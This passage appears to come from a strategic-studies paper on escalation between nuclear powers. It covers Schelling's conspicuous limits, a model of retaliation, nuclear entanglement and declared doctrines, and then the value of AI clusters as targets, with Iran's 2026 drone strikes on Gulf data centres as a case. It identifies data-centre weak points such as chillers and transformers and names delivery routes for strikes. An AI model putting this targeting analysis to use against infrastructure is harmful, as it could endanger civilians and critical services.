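Public anger also depends only loosely on a target's value. In the 2019 crisis, the fate of one captured Indian pilot mattered far more than the price of his aircraft. A strike that wrecked an expensive factory without killing anyone might cause less outrage than a shell that landed on a school.

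### Fear of the next attack

If a rival can destroy one power station without facing retaliation, little deters it from attacking the others. A government that ignores an attack on a border post puts its other border posts at risk, but it can withstand losing those. If it ignores an attack on its main oil terminal, it may be risking much of its economy.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) considered what would happen if the United States used nuclear weapons to defend Quemoy, a Taiwanese-held island just off the Chinese coast. He thought that China or the Soviet Union would then care less about the island than about avoiding a "submissive role" in every later confrontation. He compared this to a teacher whose pupil pulls a knife during an argument. The teacher then has to think mainly about how to behave when someone pulls a knife,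 rather than about the subject of the argument.

This reasoning assumes that retaliation deters further attacks, and there is little support for that in the record. Pakistan retaliated with air strikes in 2019, but India launched a much larger attack in 2025. Russia's attacks on the Ukrainian grid have not stopped Ukraine from attacking Russian refineries. Retaliation can also provoke the attack it was supposed to prevent, because the other government also worries about looking submissive. Defenders of retaliation can reply that the next attack would have come sooner or been worse without it, which is hard to test.

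### A position that retaliation cannot restore

Some sites matter mainly because they give a state an advantage over a rival. If an attack removes that advantage, retaliating on the same scale may not restore it.

Imagine two rivals, A and B, that each build ten submarines a year. A builds all its submarines at one yard, while B has five yards that build two each. B destroys A's yard. If A destroys one of B's yards in return, A builds no submarines and B still builds eight. To make the two countries equal again, A would have to destroy all five. A's leaders would call this restoring the balance, but B's leaders would see it as five attacks in response to one.

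A government in A's position might also act before its rival can use the advantage. Asim Munir's reported threat to destroy an Indian dam as soon as India finished it rests on similar reasoning, though India did not yet have the advantage.

Most losses are too brief for this to matter much. Countries can import fuel and fill in craters, and American analysts pointed out in 1969 that China could rebuild its nuclear sites. Rebuilding may restore a country's position more safely than bombing would. This explanation is strongest for assets that are hard to replace and whose absence for a year or two would let a rival get permanently ahead.

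A country that has just become weaker also has a reason to be careful, since it would do worse in a war. But weaker states do not all behave alike. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, the former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood (2026) observes that Pakistan persistently challenges India, but India does not do the same to China, which is stronger than India. Sood is not neutral about Pakistan, but he is right that the two countries behave differently.

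### What the victim thinks the attacker wants

A government also has to guess why it was attacked. In an article for openDemocracy, the political scientist Max Abrahms reports that militant groups that mainly attack civilians do not achieve their political aims, and contrasts them with guerrillas who attack soldiers. He explains this with correspondent inference theory, developed by the psychologist Edward Jones in the 1970s, which holds that people infer what others want from the effects of what they do. If an attack kills civilians, the public concludes that the attackers want to destroy its society, and sees no point in concessions.

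Governments may reason in a similar way about each other. A government that loses a radar may suppose the attacker wants to win the current battle, but if it loses its power stations, it may suppose the attacker wants to cripple it. Al Majalla's *Beijing’s Nuclear Option* describes a more extreme case, in which American attacks damage China's nuclear forces during a conventional war. Chinese leaders might then conclude that Washington wanted to disarm them completely, perhaps to overthrow them.

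An innocent explanation can help prevent escalation. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a nuclear-capable cruise missile that flew 124 kilometres into Pakistan and reportedly damaged civilian property. The BBC's *How real is the risk of nuclear war between India and Pakistan?* (2025) recounts Pakistan's complaint that India did not use the military hotline or make a public statement for two days. Pakistan did not fire back, and India later sacked three air force officers. The damage was slight, so the case does not show how much an innocent explanation would help after a serious loss. The accident also happened at a quiet time, and an Indian missile in May 2025 would have been much harder to explain.

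The evidence from militant groups is only suggestive. Groups that attack civilians may differ from guerrillas in other ways, for instance by making more extreme demands. Abrahms also compares civilian targets with military ones, rather than low-value targets with high-value ones. Leaders' own suspicions also affect how they interpret an adversary's actions. Mao Zedong and Lin Biao, for example, suspected that an offer of border talks was cover for a surprise attack.

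### A simple model of the reply

Why would a government that feared war still choose a large reply? Suppose it is considering a reply, r. The value of that reply to the government is:

s(r)F − C(r) − q(r)W

F, the future value at risk, is what the country could lose in further attacks. The reply lowers the chance of those attacks by s. C is the direct loss from replying, including weapons, lives and diplomatic damage. The reply also adds a chance, q, of an uncontrolled war, in which the country would lose W.

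The numbers below are invented and the units are arbitrary. A small reply has s = 0.2, C = 1 and q = 0.001, and a large one has s = 0.5, C = 5 and q = 0.02. Doing nothing is worth zero.

| Future value at risk (F) | Small reply, W = 1,000 | Large reply, W = 1,000 | Small reply, W = 2,000 | Large reply, W = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | −15 | 1 | −35 |
| 100 | 18 | 25 | 17 | 5 |
| 500 | 98 | 225 | 97 | 205 |

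If W is 1,000 and F is 20, the small reply is worth 2 and the large one −15, so the government chooses the small one. If F is 500 instead, the large reply is worth 225 and the small one 98, so it chooses the large one. The two are equally good when F is about 77. Above that, even a government that is not angry and makes no mistakes chooses the large reply, which is twenty times as likely to start an uncontrolled war.

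If W doubles to 2,000, the switch moves up to F = 140. Fear of war restrains the reply because more has to be at risk before the government will accept the danger of hitting back hard. But if enough is at risk, only a very great fear of war will keep the reply small. At F = 500, W would have to reach roughly 7,700 before the small reply became the better one.

If W is set at 100,000, on the grounds that a nuclear war would be far worse than any other outcome, even the small reply is not worth making until F passes about 500. Yet India and Pakistan have both hit back over losses that came nowhere near threatening their survival. Either their leaders thought the chance of nuclear war was far below one in a thousand, or they were not reasoning like this at all. The result therefore depends heavily on q, which nobody knows how to measure.

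The model leaves out the damage already done, which affects the decisions of an angry government but not a calculating one. It also has no term for relative power, so it undervalues retaliation that destroys the rival's equivalent asset. It includes the victim's beliefs about the attacker's aims only indirectly, through F, which rises if the victim thinks the attacker wants to ruin it.

The model also omits the rival's next move. If the two sides exchange five large replies, each with an independent 2% chance of starting an uncontrolled war, the total chance is nearly 10%. A reply can also provoke more attacks than it prevents, which would make s negative. Governments have more than two options. They can wait, impose sanctions, retaliate secretly, or send a protest note, as Moscow did after the Americans strafed Sukhaya Rechka.

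F and W are also not really independent. A government that already expects to lose most of what it has will think there is less left for a war to destroy. So as F rises towards national survival, W effectively falls, and leaders may become bolder than the table suggests.

### Boundaries that both sides can see

The risk of uncontrolled war depends partly on whether a state can tell where its enemy's retaliation will stop. Schelling argues that enemies who cannot talk freely can still settle on limits, but only if the limits are conspicuous. A limit must differ in kind from the alternatives, because neither side has reason to expect the other to stop at a point that differs only in degree.

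His simplest example is an army retreating towards a river. If it stops at the river, both sides can expect it to make a stand. If it gives up the river too, it has no obvious place to stop next, so the enemy has good reason to keep pushing.

The same idea helps to explain why Germany and the Western Allies did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, although Japan used it in China. "No gas" was the only rule that each side could expect the other to think of, though a more complicated rule, such as using gas only against soldiers or only in defence, might have been fairer. Schelling gives the coastline, the Yalu River and the distinction between atomic bombs and all other weapons as similar limits in the Korean War.

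Schelling also proposes a test in which several people each write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, without consulting each other, and win a prize only if they all write the same thing. He predicts that people who choose simple limits, such as no use at all, will find others who agree with them, while people who choose a maximum size of bomb will find hardly anyone who does.

If this is right, crossing a boundary can matter more than the amount of damage. At Kargil, India kept its aircraft on its own side of the Line of Control. A single Indian bomb on a supply depot across the line would have done far less damage than the ground battles, but Pakistan would no longer have known where India meant to stop.

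Breaking one limit also makes the others less reliable. Schelling writes that governments may respect a limit because they cannot be sure of finding a new one in time if they break it. A side may even accept a local defeat for this reason. So a government takes a greater risk by replying in a new place, or against a new kind of target, than by replying in the same place. If A bombs B's oil terminal and B then attacks A's satellites, the exchange no longer has an obvious boundary.

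There may be no such boundary between military bases and industry. Schelling was sceptical about limits on targets, at least for nuclear weapons, because he thought the only limit obvious enough was no targets at all. Conventional attacks raise a similar difficulty. A fuel tank on an air base is a military target, but a civilian tank next door may supply the same aircraft, and the refinery that fills both tanks is harder to classify.

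A rule of "no attacks on industry" is simple, and India and Pakistan have followed something close to it. Schelling thought that limits get their force from precedent, so each war in which the two countries spare refineries should strengthen the expectation that they will do so in the next. But both sides have to share that expectation, and Pakistani officers have been talking about India's eastern industrial cities as possible targets. Iran and Israel have already abandoned any such limit in attacking each other.

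Analysts may recognise these boundaries only in hindsight, since they can usually find a river or a parallel near wherever a war stopped. Schelling mentions that the narrow "waist" of Korea was a strong alternative to the 38th parallel, so the theory could have explained either outcome. He also says that the theory does not tell us how likely a war is to stay limited.

### Escalation that nobody chose

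An attacker can respect a boundary only if it knows which side of the boundary a target is on. Barry Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992) describes how ordinary conventional operations could create pressure to use nuclear weapons. One side sinks submarines or destroys radars as a normal part of fighting, and the other sees its nuclear deterrent disappearing. This is different from an accident, such as a computer failure, and from a deliberate decision to start a nuclear war.

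Posen studied the military competition between East and West in Europe in the 1980s, and expected smaller nuclear powers to face similar problems. The war he analysed never took place, so his argument rests on the two sides' forces and plans.

Entanglement between nuclear and conventional forces makes this more likely. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) gives several examples. China's DF-26 missile can reportedly carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. American early-warning satellites detect nuclear attacks and also help defend against conventional missiles. Russia keeps nuclear-capable bombers at the same bases as other aircraft. A later example is India's strike on Nur Khan, an air base about a kilometre from the offices that manage Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

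Acton and his co-authors describe three ways in which an attack on such a target could lead to escalation:

- Crisis instability. The victim fears that it is about to lose its nuclear forces, so it disperses its missiles, makes nuclear threats or, in an extreme case, uses the weapons first. The attacker may in turn mistake the dispersal for preparation to launch.
- Misinterpreted warning. An attacker blinds a satellite so that its conventional missiles can get through. The victim thinks a nuclear attack is coming.
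- The damage-limitation window. The victim does not expect a nuclear attack yet, but worries that without its sensors it could no longer find and destroy enemy missiles if one came later. It feels that it must act while it still can. This applies mainly to the United States, whose strategy includes such operations.

In each of these cases, the victim loses much more than the attacker meant to destroy. The attacker sees a radar as equipment for guiding air-defence missiles, while its owner may see it as part of what the country needs to survive. A government that plans a limited strike by adding up the cost of the equipment will therefore underestimate the retaliation.

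Damage to industry could also contribute to escalation. Acton and colleagues consider a long conventional war in which the United States attacks Russian forces and urban and industrial infrastructure. They think Moscow might launch limited nuclear strikes if it came to believe that its nuclear forces were next. Attacks on factories could make Russian leaders more ready to believe this, though the loss of the factories would not be the direct reason for the strikes.

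The Pentagon has recognised part of the problem. Its 2019 report on China, quoted in Defense News' *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*, warned that attacks on command centres for conventional missiles could create "nuclear use-or-lose pressures", but gave no guidance on how American war plans should change.

Separating nuclear from conventional forces would help, but it costs money, and China may benefit from mixing them because an enemy will hesitate to attack conventional missiles if it might hit nuclear ones. Acton (2019), in *For Better or For Worse*, suggests the easiest first step is to make officers and officials aware of the danger, so that they do not assume the worst when a dual-purpose satellite fails.

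No state has ever used a nuclear weapon because of entanglement. Russia did not use one after Ukrainian drones struck its early-warning radars, but Ukraine had no nuclear missiles, so the strikes could not have been preparation for a Ukrainian nuclear attack.

### What governments have declared

Official statements about nuclear weapons show what governments want others to think they value most. They reveal less about how a government would probably respond to an attack on a refinery or factory, because they mostly leave out conventional retaliation. They also serve as threats, so governments have reason to keep them vague or to exaggerate.

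Pakistan has never published a formal nuclear doctrine. The best-known account of its thresholds comes from Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai, who then ran the Strategic Plans Division, and two Italian physicists recorded it after a visit to Pakistan. According to Cotta-Ramusino and Martellini (2002), in *Nuclear safety, nuclear stability and nuclear strategy in Pakistan*, Kidwai said that the weapons were aimed solely at India, and that Pakistan would use them only if its existence as a state was at stake. If deterrence failed, it would use them in four situations:

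- India conquers a large part of Pakistan's territory.
- India destroys a large part of its land or air forces.
- India strangles it economically.
- India destabilises it politically or creates large-scale internal subversion.

Economic strangling is the condition most directly related to a target's value. The examples were a naval blockade and stopping the waters of the Indus, both of which would affect the whole country for as long as they lasted. The loss of a single refinery or port terminal would not obviously qualify, but a campaign against all of Pakistan's ports might. Pakistan cited economic strangulation as a red line in 2002, after an Indian minister suggested scrapping the Indus Waters Treaty (Yusuf and Zeb, 2026, *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*).

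Kidwai's conditions are nearly the opposite of Schelling's conspicuous boundaries, because it is unclear how much territory is "a large part" or when economic pressure becomes strangling. Cotta-Ramusino and Martellini asked whether the conditions were too broad and too vague. Kidwai answered that there would be no nuclear war if both governments made rational decisions, because India would stay well away from the threshold. The physicists found this far from reassuring and compared the arrangement to a local doomsday machine.

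Yusuf and Zeb read the same statement as an attempt to calm people down. Western governments worried at the time that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons early in a war, and Kidwai was describing fairly extreme circumstances. Yusuf later became Pakistan's national security adviser, so he may be inclined to see its policy as responsible, but the wording supports this reading. Three of the four conditions describe national disasters, and the fourth, political destabilisation, is so vague that almost nobody could say when India had met it. Sood adds that Pakistan believes ambiguity strengthens deterrence.

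The events of May 2025 fit this reading. India damaged several air bases but did not destroy a large part of Pakistan's air force, and Pakistan replied with conventional missiles. Christopher Clary told the BBC that the danger of nuclear use stays relatively small as long as there is no major ground combat along the border. In a ground war, advancing troops might overrun Pakistani positions and force Pakistan to decide whether to use its nuclear weapons. On this view, escalation depends more on an army's advance than on the value of what it captures.

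American statements cover economic targets more directly. The Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of American nuclear policy, allowed for nuclear use in "extreme circumstances" that could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". These included attacks on civilian populations or infrastructure, and on nuclear forces and their command and warning systems. According to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, the Biden administration's 2022 review also allowed for a nuclear response to a non-nuclear strategic attack.

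That is still the policy. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, told senators that there would be no new formal posture review and called the declared policy of Trump's first term "very good" (Arms Control Association, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*). In August, Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told reporters that declared policy had not changed (Breaking Defense, 2026).

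The words "significant" and "strategic" leave the president almost complete freedom. A missile attack that destroyed a major power station could count as a significant strategic attack, but the United States could respond with conventional weapons, and an enemy would probably expect that. Acton calls the specific threat to use nuclear weapons over attacks on command systems disproportionate and warns that others may dismiss it as bluster. The nuclear threat over attacks on civilian infrastructure has the same problem unless the damage is enormous.

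Colby wants to narrow this gap by matching the nuclear options to the stakes. At a conference in Omaha in August 2026, he argued for limited nuclear options for regional crises in which American interests are "non-existential", according to the Arms Control Association (2026). In the model's terms, he wants a reply with a smaller q, which would be believable at a lower F. But Schelling's argument suggests that using any nuclear weapon, however small, would cross the most conspicuous boundary there is, so a smaller bomb might not reduce the chance of losing control by much.

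China has made the simplest promise. Its 2019 defence white paper, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026), commits it to no first use "at any time and under any circumstances". This is the kind of limit Schelling had in mind, because it depends on whether someone else has used a nuclear weapon, however much damage an attack does. Taken literally, the promise would rule out a nuclear reply even if conventional missiles destroyed China's most valuable industrial site.

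People disagree about whether the promise would hold in a war. Acton and colleagues, two of whom are Chinese, report that almost all Chinese analysts place great trust in it. Foreign officials and experts are more sceptical, particularly about what China would do if conventional weapons were destroying its nuclear forces. Al Majalla describes how Beijing might then reluctantly choose a nuclear strike small enough to avoid full-scale retaliation.

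China's forces are also changing. Sood notes that China is deploying missiles it can launch quickly and adopting an early-warning counterstrike strategy, which has led to speculation that it will launch as soon as it detects an attack. China has not officially announced a change in policy. Launching on warning would not necessarily break the pledge, since China could wait for warning of a nuclear attack, but it would make a false warning more dangerous.

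Both sides of this debate mostly discuss attacks on nuclear forces. There is much less reason to think China would break its pledge over an economic loss alone, unless the loss looked like the start of an attempt to destroy the state.

China could keep its no-first-use pledge and still reply with conventional missiles, cyberattacks or a wider war. It first made the pledge in 1964, and in 1969 it told Moscow that an attack on its nuclear bases would mean unlimited war. The two positions were consistent because the pledge covered only the first use of nuclear weapons. China has never promised to limit how long or how widely it would fight, so an attacker could not rely on the pledge to keep a conflict limited.

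## What AI clusters are worth and how exposed they are

The largest AI clusters are economic and strategic-industrial sites, like refineries and power stations, but estimates of their value differ enormously. A smaller data centre that hosts shop websites and office email has much less strategic value. Either kind may also have a military role, because armed forces and banks rent computing power from the same companies.

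### Where the chips are

*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), projects that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or 2% of US GDP, and that companies and governments worldwide will spend almost $1 trillion on data centres. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon alone has committed $220 billion for 2026, mostly for new infrastructure.

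In 2025, about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States and 14% were in China. The Chinese state has put more than $150 billion into the AI supply chain since 2014, and in 2024 it added a package worth up to $47.5 billion. These sums leave out spending by Chinese companies, so they are hard to compare with American figures.

China's main difficulty is getting chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it made only 1% to 4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025, and American export controls limit what it can buy abroad. Losing a cluster may therefore hurt a Chinese owner more than losing a larger one would hurt an American owner.

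Engineers usually describe the size of a data centre by the electricity it can use. A typical nuclear power station produces a gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts. By December 2025, OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips on more than 200 megawatts. A larger campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, appears to have more computing power than Europe's publicly reported major AI data centres combined.

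Even so, New Carlisle probably holds only a few per cent of the world's AI computing power, so a rival would have to destroy several sites to cripple American AI. Computing power is more concentrated by owner than by site. Google owns about a quarter of the world's total, but spreads it over many sites.

Nobody has had to rebuild a large AI cluster after an attack, so construction times are the best guide to how long it would take. A typical American project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips, though OpenAI had the first part of the Abilene campus running in 13. Rebuilding could be quicker, because the owner would already have the land and permits. It could also be slower, because the large transformers that connect a site to the grid take more than two years on average to arrive in North America, and sometimes five. An attack that destroyed only the transformers might close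 a campus for as long as one that flattened it, unless the government took replacements from other projects. If only the transformers were destroyed, though, the owner could move the chips to another site.

### Hardware, services and future power

The buildings and chips are the easiest part of a cluster to price. The planned one-gigawatt Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi is expected to cost $30 billion. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that each year of delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt site about $550 million. If an attack destroyed a campus like Stargate's in the United States and rebuilding took two years, the delay would cost $11 billion at ten times that rate, bringing the total loss to about $41 billion.

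That loss would give the company a terrible year, but it is only a little over 0.1% of American GDP, or about 0.2% if the hardware cost twice as much. Owners also replace chips and servers every three to six years anyway. Judged by price alone, the United States could afford to lose even a very large cluster.

The services that run on a cluster are harder to value. A 100-megawatt site with current chips can earn nearly $200 million a month, and its customers presumably get more from it than they pay. Some services are military. Maven, a battlefield software system that the US military uses, runs on Amazon's cloud, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) cites news reports that American forces used Anthropic's AI model Claude to identify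 targets and simulate battles during the strikes on Iran. Claude also runs on Amazon's cloud.

Cloud companies can usually move a service to another site if they have a copy of the data and some spare machines. A banking app needs relatively few machines, but an AI developer that lost 100,000 chips would need another 100,000, and hardly anyone has that many idle. So an attack would cause a modest loss of services if it hit one ordinary data centre, and a much greater loss if it hit a leading cluster or several sites at once.

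Most of the disagreement is about the power that advanced AI might bring. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect AI to drive economic growth and create new military capabilities. They also describe how a lead could grow as more computing power produces better models, which bring in more customers and help build the next generation. On this view, a country that loses a cluster loses both money and some of its chance of leading in AI.

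A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how large the loss of future power could be. Suppose a lasting lead in AI were worth 10% of American GDP every year for ten years, or about $33 trillion. If losing one cluster reduced the chance of getting that lead by one percentage point, the expected loss would be about $330 billion, eight times the commercial loss. A government that expected superintelligence soon, and thought the cluster might determine who built it first, would use much larger numbers, while one that regarded AI as a useful but ordinary technology might put that loss close to zero.

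There are good reasons to doubt the larger estimates. A developer can store copies of a trained model in several places, so destroying the chips would not destroy the model. Brookings says that computing once went mostly to training, but that running models and continuing research now account for a growing share. If that continues, more of the value will lie in work that developers can spread over many sites. The consultancy McKinsey expects running models to use more energy than training them from 2027, but a report by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI found the direction of the trend unclear.

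Because of this disagreement, the same missile strike could cause a limited crisis if the victim thought mainly about insurance and repairs, but a much worse one if it thought it had lost the AI race.

### Refineries, air bases and nuclear plants

The table compares a leading AI cluster with three more familiar targets. The entries are rough judgements, and individual sites vary a great deal.

| | AI cluster | Refinery | Air base | Nuclear power plant |
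|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to replace | One to two years or more, depending on chips and transformers | Weeks to years, depending on what is hit | Days for runways, much longer for aircraft | Many years for a reactor |
| Civilian dependence | Low for a training site, high for a cloud site | High, though imports can help | Low | High |
| Military use | Often hidden from outsiders | Makes fuel for the armed forces | Direct | Usually indirect, through the power grid |
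| Deaths likely in an attack | Few, unless staff are inside in numbers | Some, from fire and explosion | Mostly military | Few from the blast, possibly many from radiation |
| Symbolic weight | National ambition in technology | Economic strength | The honour of the armed forces | Very high, because of the fear of radiation |

The refinery is the closest match to a data centre, since an attacker can close either one by hitting a few pieces of equipment. Reuters' *Iran’s precision strikes picked apart Gulf infrastructure, blunting US war plans* (2026) counted at least 135 attacks by Iran on 84 infrastructure sites in the Gulf. At Ras Laffan in Qatar, missiles hit two of the "cold boxes" that turn gas into liquid. A data centre's equivalent weak points are its chillers and generators, which often stand outside. Sam Winter-Levy, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper, told the *Financial Times* that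 knocking out some of the chillers could take a whole site offline.

Owners can reinforce buildings, jam drones or pay for air defences. Brookings warns that these measures are expensive and may not stop a sustained attack by cheap drones.

But people would hardly notice the loss of a site that only trained models, whereas they quickly notice a fuel shortage. Demands for retaliation would come mainly from leaders and officials who believed the cluster mattered. That might make it easier for a government not to retaliate, but it would also leave the decision to the people most likely to value the cluster highly.

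An air base is almost the opposite, because its owner expects attacks in a war and keeps crews ready to fill the craters, as Pakistan did at Sargodha in 2025. Nuclear plants have some protection that clusters lack, since a damaged reactor can contaminate land for decades, and the 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan prohibits attacks on reactors but not on data centres.

### The drones of 1 March 2026

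The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring states. Before dawn on 1 March, Shahed drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. A drone that landed near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, damaged it, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* notes that this drone may have narrowly missed the data centre or had a different target.

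The drone attacks damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. AWS divides each of its cloud regions into separate zones so that customers can switch to another if one fails. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the drones impaired two of the three UAE zones at once, as well as one in Bahrain.

Two of the UAE's biggest banks, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank, had trouble with their apps and phone lines, and the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay went offline, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026). Ride-hailing and delivery apps failed too. Small Wars Journal (2026) says the disruption lasted more than 24 hours.

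The data centres themselves took far longer to recover. At the end of April, Amazon said repairs would take several months (Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026)). In September it said it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of the UAE zones. Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports permanent losses in Bahrain as well. Most customers had restarted elsewhere by then, using backups or data they could still reach, and Amazon was replacing the damaged equipment.

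Iran's Fars news agency said the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. This explanation is strange, because attacking a data centre reveals little about what it is used for. Bahrain also seems to be the only one of the three sites that the drones did not hit directly. There is no public evidence that American or Israeli forces were using any of them. AWS would not discuss the matter with DefenseScoop, whose article *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* quotes an air force contractor as saying that AWS keeps sensitive American military data in the United States.

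RUSI thinks Iran probably did not know who used the sites. It suggests that Iran also wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf and make ordinary people feel the war's effects. A researcher at Georgia Tech suggests that Iran may have hit the data centres simply because it could. Iran launched thousands of weapons at the UAE and Bahrain, and data centres are big buildings with no air defences of their own.

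### Threats to other companies

On 11 March a strike hit a data centre of Bank Sepah in Tehran. The bank pays much of Iran's military and was processing salaries at the time, according to The Jerusalem Post. SMEX, a digital-rights group, cites reports that American and Israeli forces hit at least two data centres in the city. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes an American attack on an Iranian data centre as a response to Iran's attacks on its neighbours' data centres. That may be right, but a bank that pays soldiers would have been an attractive target even without those attacks.

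Iran then widened its threats. A news agency close to the Guards published a list of 29 technology sites in the region belonging to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. On 31 March the Guards named 18 companies, including the Emirati AI company G42, and accused American technology firms of helping to find assassination targets. They threatened to destroy one company facility for every assassination in Iran, starting the following evening, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*.

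An unnamed White House official replied that the US military was ready to stop any attacks and that Iranian missile and drone launches had fallen by 90% (Polskie Radio's *White House says U.S. military ready to counter Iran* (2026)). The official did not threaten a specific punishment for attacking a data centre.

Bahrain reported a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack on 1 April. A source told the *Financial Times* that the strike had damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain (Pattanaik, 2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards also claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, but Dubai's government denied it (China Daily, 2026).

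On 3 April, an Iranian general released a video with satellite pictures of the Stargate site in Abu Dhabi. He threatened to attack it if Donald Trump carried out his own threat to bomb Iranian power stations and desalination plants. In July, after a lull in the fighting, the Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's main hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles in retaliation for an American strike on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation at the time. CNN later reported the attack as fact and mentioned satellite images of extensive damage, though some of it could date from the spring.

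Iran has twice presented a data centre as a fair exchange for a power station. This suggests that its commanders see data centres as major industrial assets, or at least want others to think so. The July attack is weaker evidence than the threat to Stargate, because Amazon's Bahrain region had already been offline for months and Amazon had little left to lose there.

### Data centres as wartime targets

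*Clouds of war* (2026), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the March attacks as the first documented case of a state deliberately attacking commercial data centres in a war. Other armed forces will have noticed that the attacks were cheap and put sites out of action for more than half a year.

An attacker can also easily claim a military reason for striking a data centre. Under the law of war, a data centre is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. According to Just Security, the owner's contract with the Pentagon is not enough, because the particular site must be serving the armed forces or about to do so. If in doubt, the attacker should treat the site as civilian.

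Those rules are hard to apply to the cloud. Lawfare notes that military and civilian customers may share the same machines, separated only by software. Cloud companies do not publish which customers use which building. An attacker can usually say it suspected military use, and outsiders can rarely prove otherwise.

Iran claimed that the data centres were helping its enemies to fight. A state that bombed a cluster because of what its AI might do in several years would have a weaker legal case. The military advantage must be more than hypothetical or speculative, and Just Security adds that having trained a military AI system in the past does not make a data centre a lawful target. A cluster's future capabilities, which are what would most likely tempt a rival into a preventive strike, are therefore the hardest to use as a legal justification.

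The attacks seem to have done less harm to the Gulf's AI industry than many people expected. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) argues that Iran failed to stop it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a short war would leave returns on a data centre in the UAE 1.7% below those in the United States, and a long one 7.8% below, though they call these figures highly uncertain. Investors will evidently accept some risk of drone attacks if the profits are high enough.

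### Why the Gulf is a weak guide to a nuclear dyad

The sites Iran hit were ordinary commercial data centres. Amazon opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022, and there is no public sign that either held one of the world's leading AI clusters. Customers lost data and money, but the attacks did not visibly change who was ahead in AI. Stargate would have been a much better test, but Iran is not known to have attacked it.

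The buildings also stood outside the United States. An American company lost property, but most of the people who could not access their bank accounts lived in the Gulf. A strike on New Carlisle would hit an American company and an American national project on American soil.

As with the attacks on Russian and Israeli refineries, the war had already begun when Iran attacked the data centres, which were only a handful of the dozens of infrastructure sites it attacked. These attacks therefore don't show whether the United States would have gone to war over a data centre alone.

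Finally, the strikes on data centres in Tehran are also a weak guide, because Iran has no nuclear weapons. No state has yet bombed a data centre in a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

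## A strike on AI clusters compared with the record

Suppose the United States bombed one of China's leading AI clusters in peacetime, or China bombed an American one. Suppose also that the attacker used conventional weapons, admitted the strike and said it wanted no wider war. Some features of that attack would resemble what nuclear-armed states have already done to each other, but others would be new.

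### Five features of such an attack

| Feature | What nuclear-armed states have openly done to each other | A strike on AI clusters | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target class | Hit border posts, militant camps, radars and air bases | Hits a strategic homeland asset | None |
| Depth in the homeland | Reached up to about 200 km from the border | Often has to reach 500 km or more from the coast | Partial |
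| Number of sites | Hit nine in one night and at least eleven in another | Hits one as a warning, or several dozen for a long delay | Only for a small strike |
| Purpose | Answered an attack, fought over ground or warned a rival off | Stops a rival from gaining a future advantage | None |
| Ability to be repeated | Exchanged missiles and drones for four days | Continues for months or years as the owner rebuilds | Only for the first few days |

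The number of sites is the easiest feature to match. A raid on one AI campus, or even five, would hit fewer places than India attacked on 7 May 2025.

The depth of a strike on an AI cluster is harder to match to the record. India's furthest targets that month were roughly 200 kilometres from the border. The Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, is about 500 kilometres from the nearest coast, and China has encouraged companies to build data centres in inland provinces such as Guizhou and Gansu. The distance matters less than what an attacker must do to cover it. American aircraft would have to get past Chinese air defences, usually by destroying radars and missile batteries first. India skipped this step on the first night and lost several jets. If the United States took this step, it would hit several military sites to reach one civilian site, and some of the radars might also serve China's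 nuclear forces.

China would have a different problem, because it has few conventional weapons that can reach the middle of the United States from Chinese territory. Its intercontinental missiles can, but China built them to carry nuclear warheads, and American officers, with about half an hour to guess what was on one, might mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one. Cruise missiles fired from submarines, or drones smuggled in by lorry, would avoid that danger.

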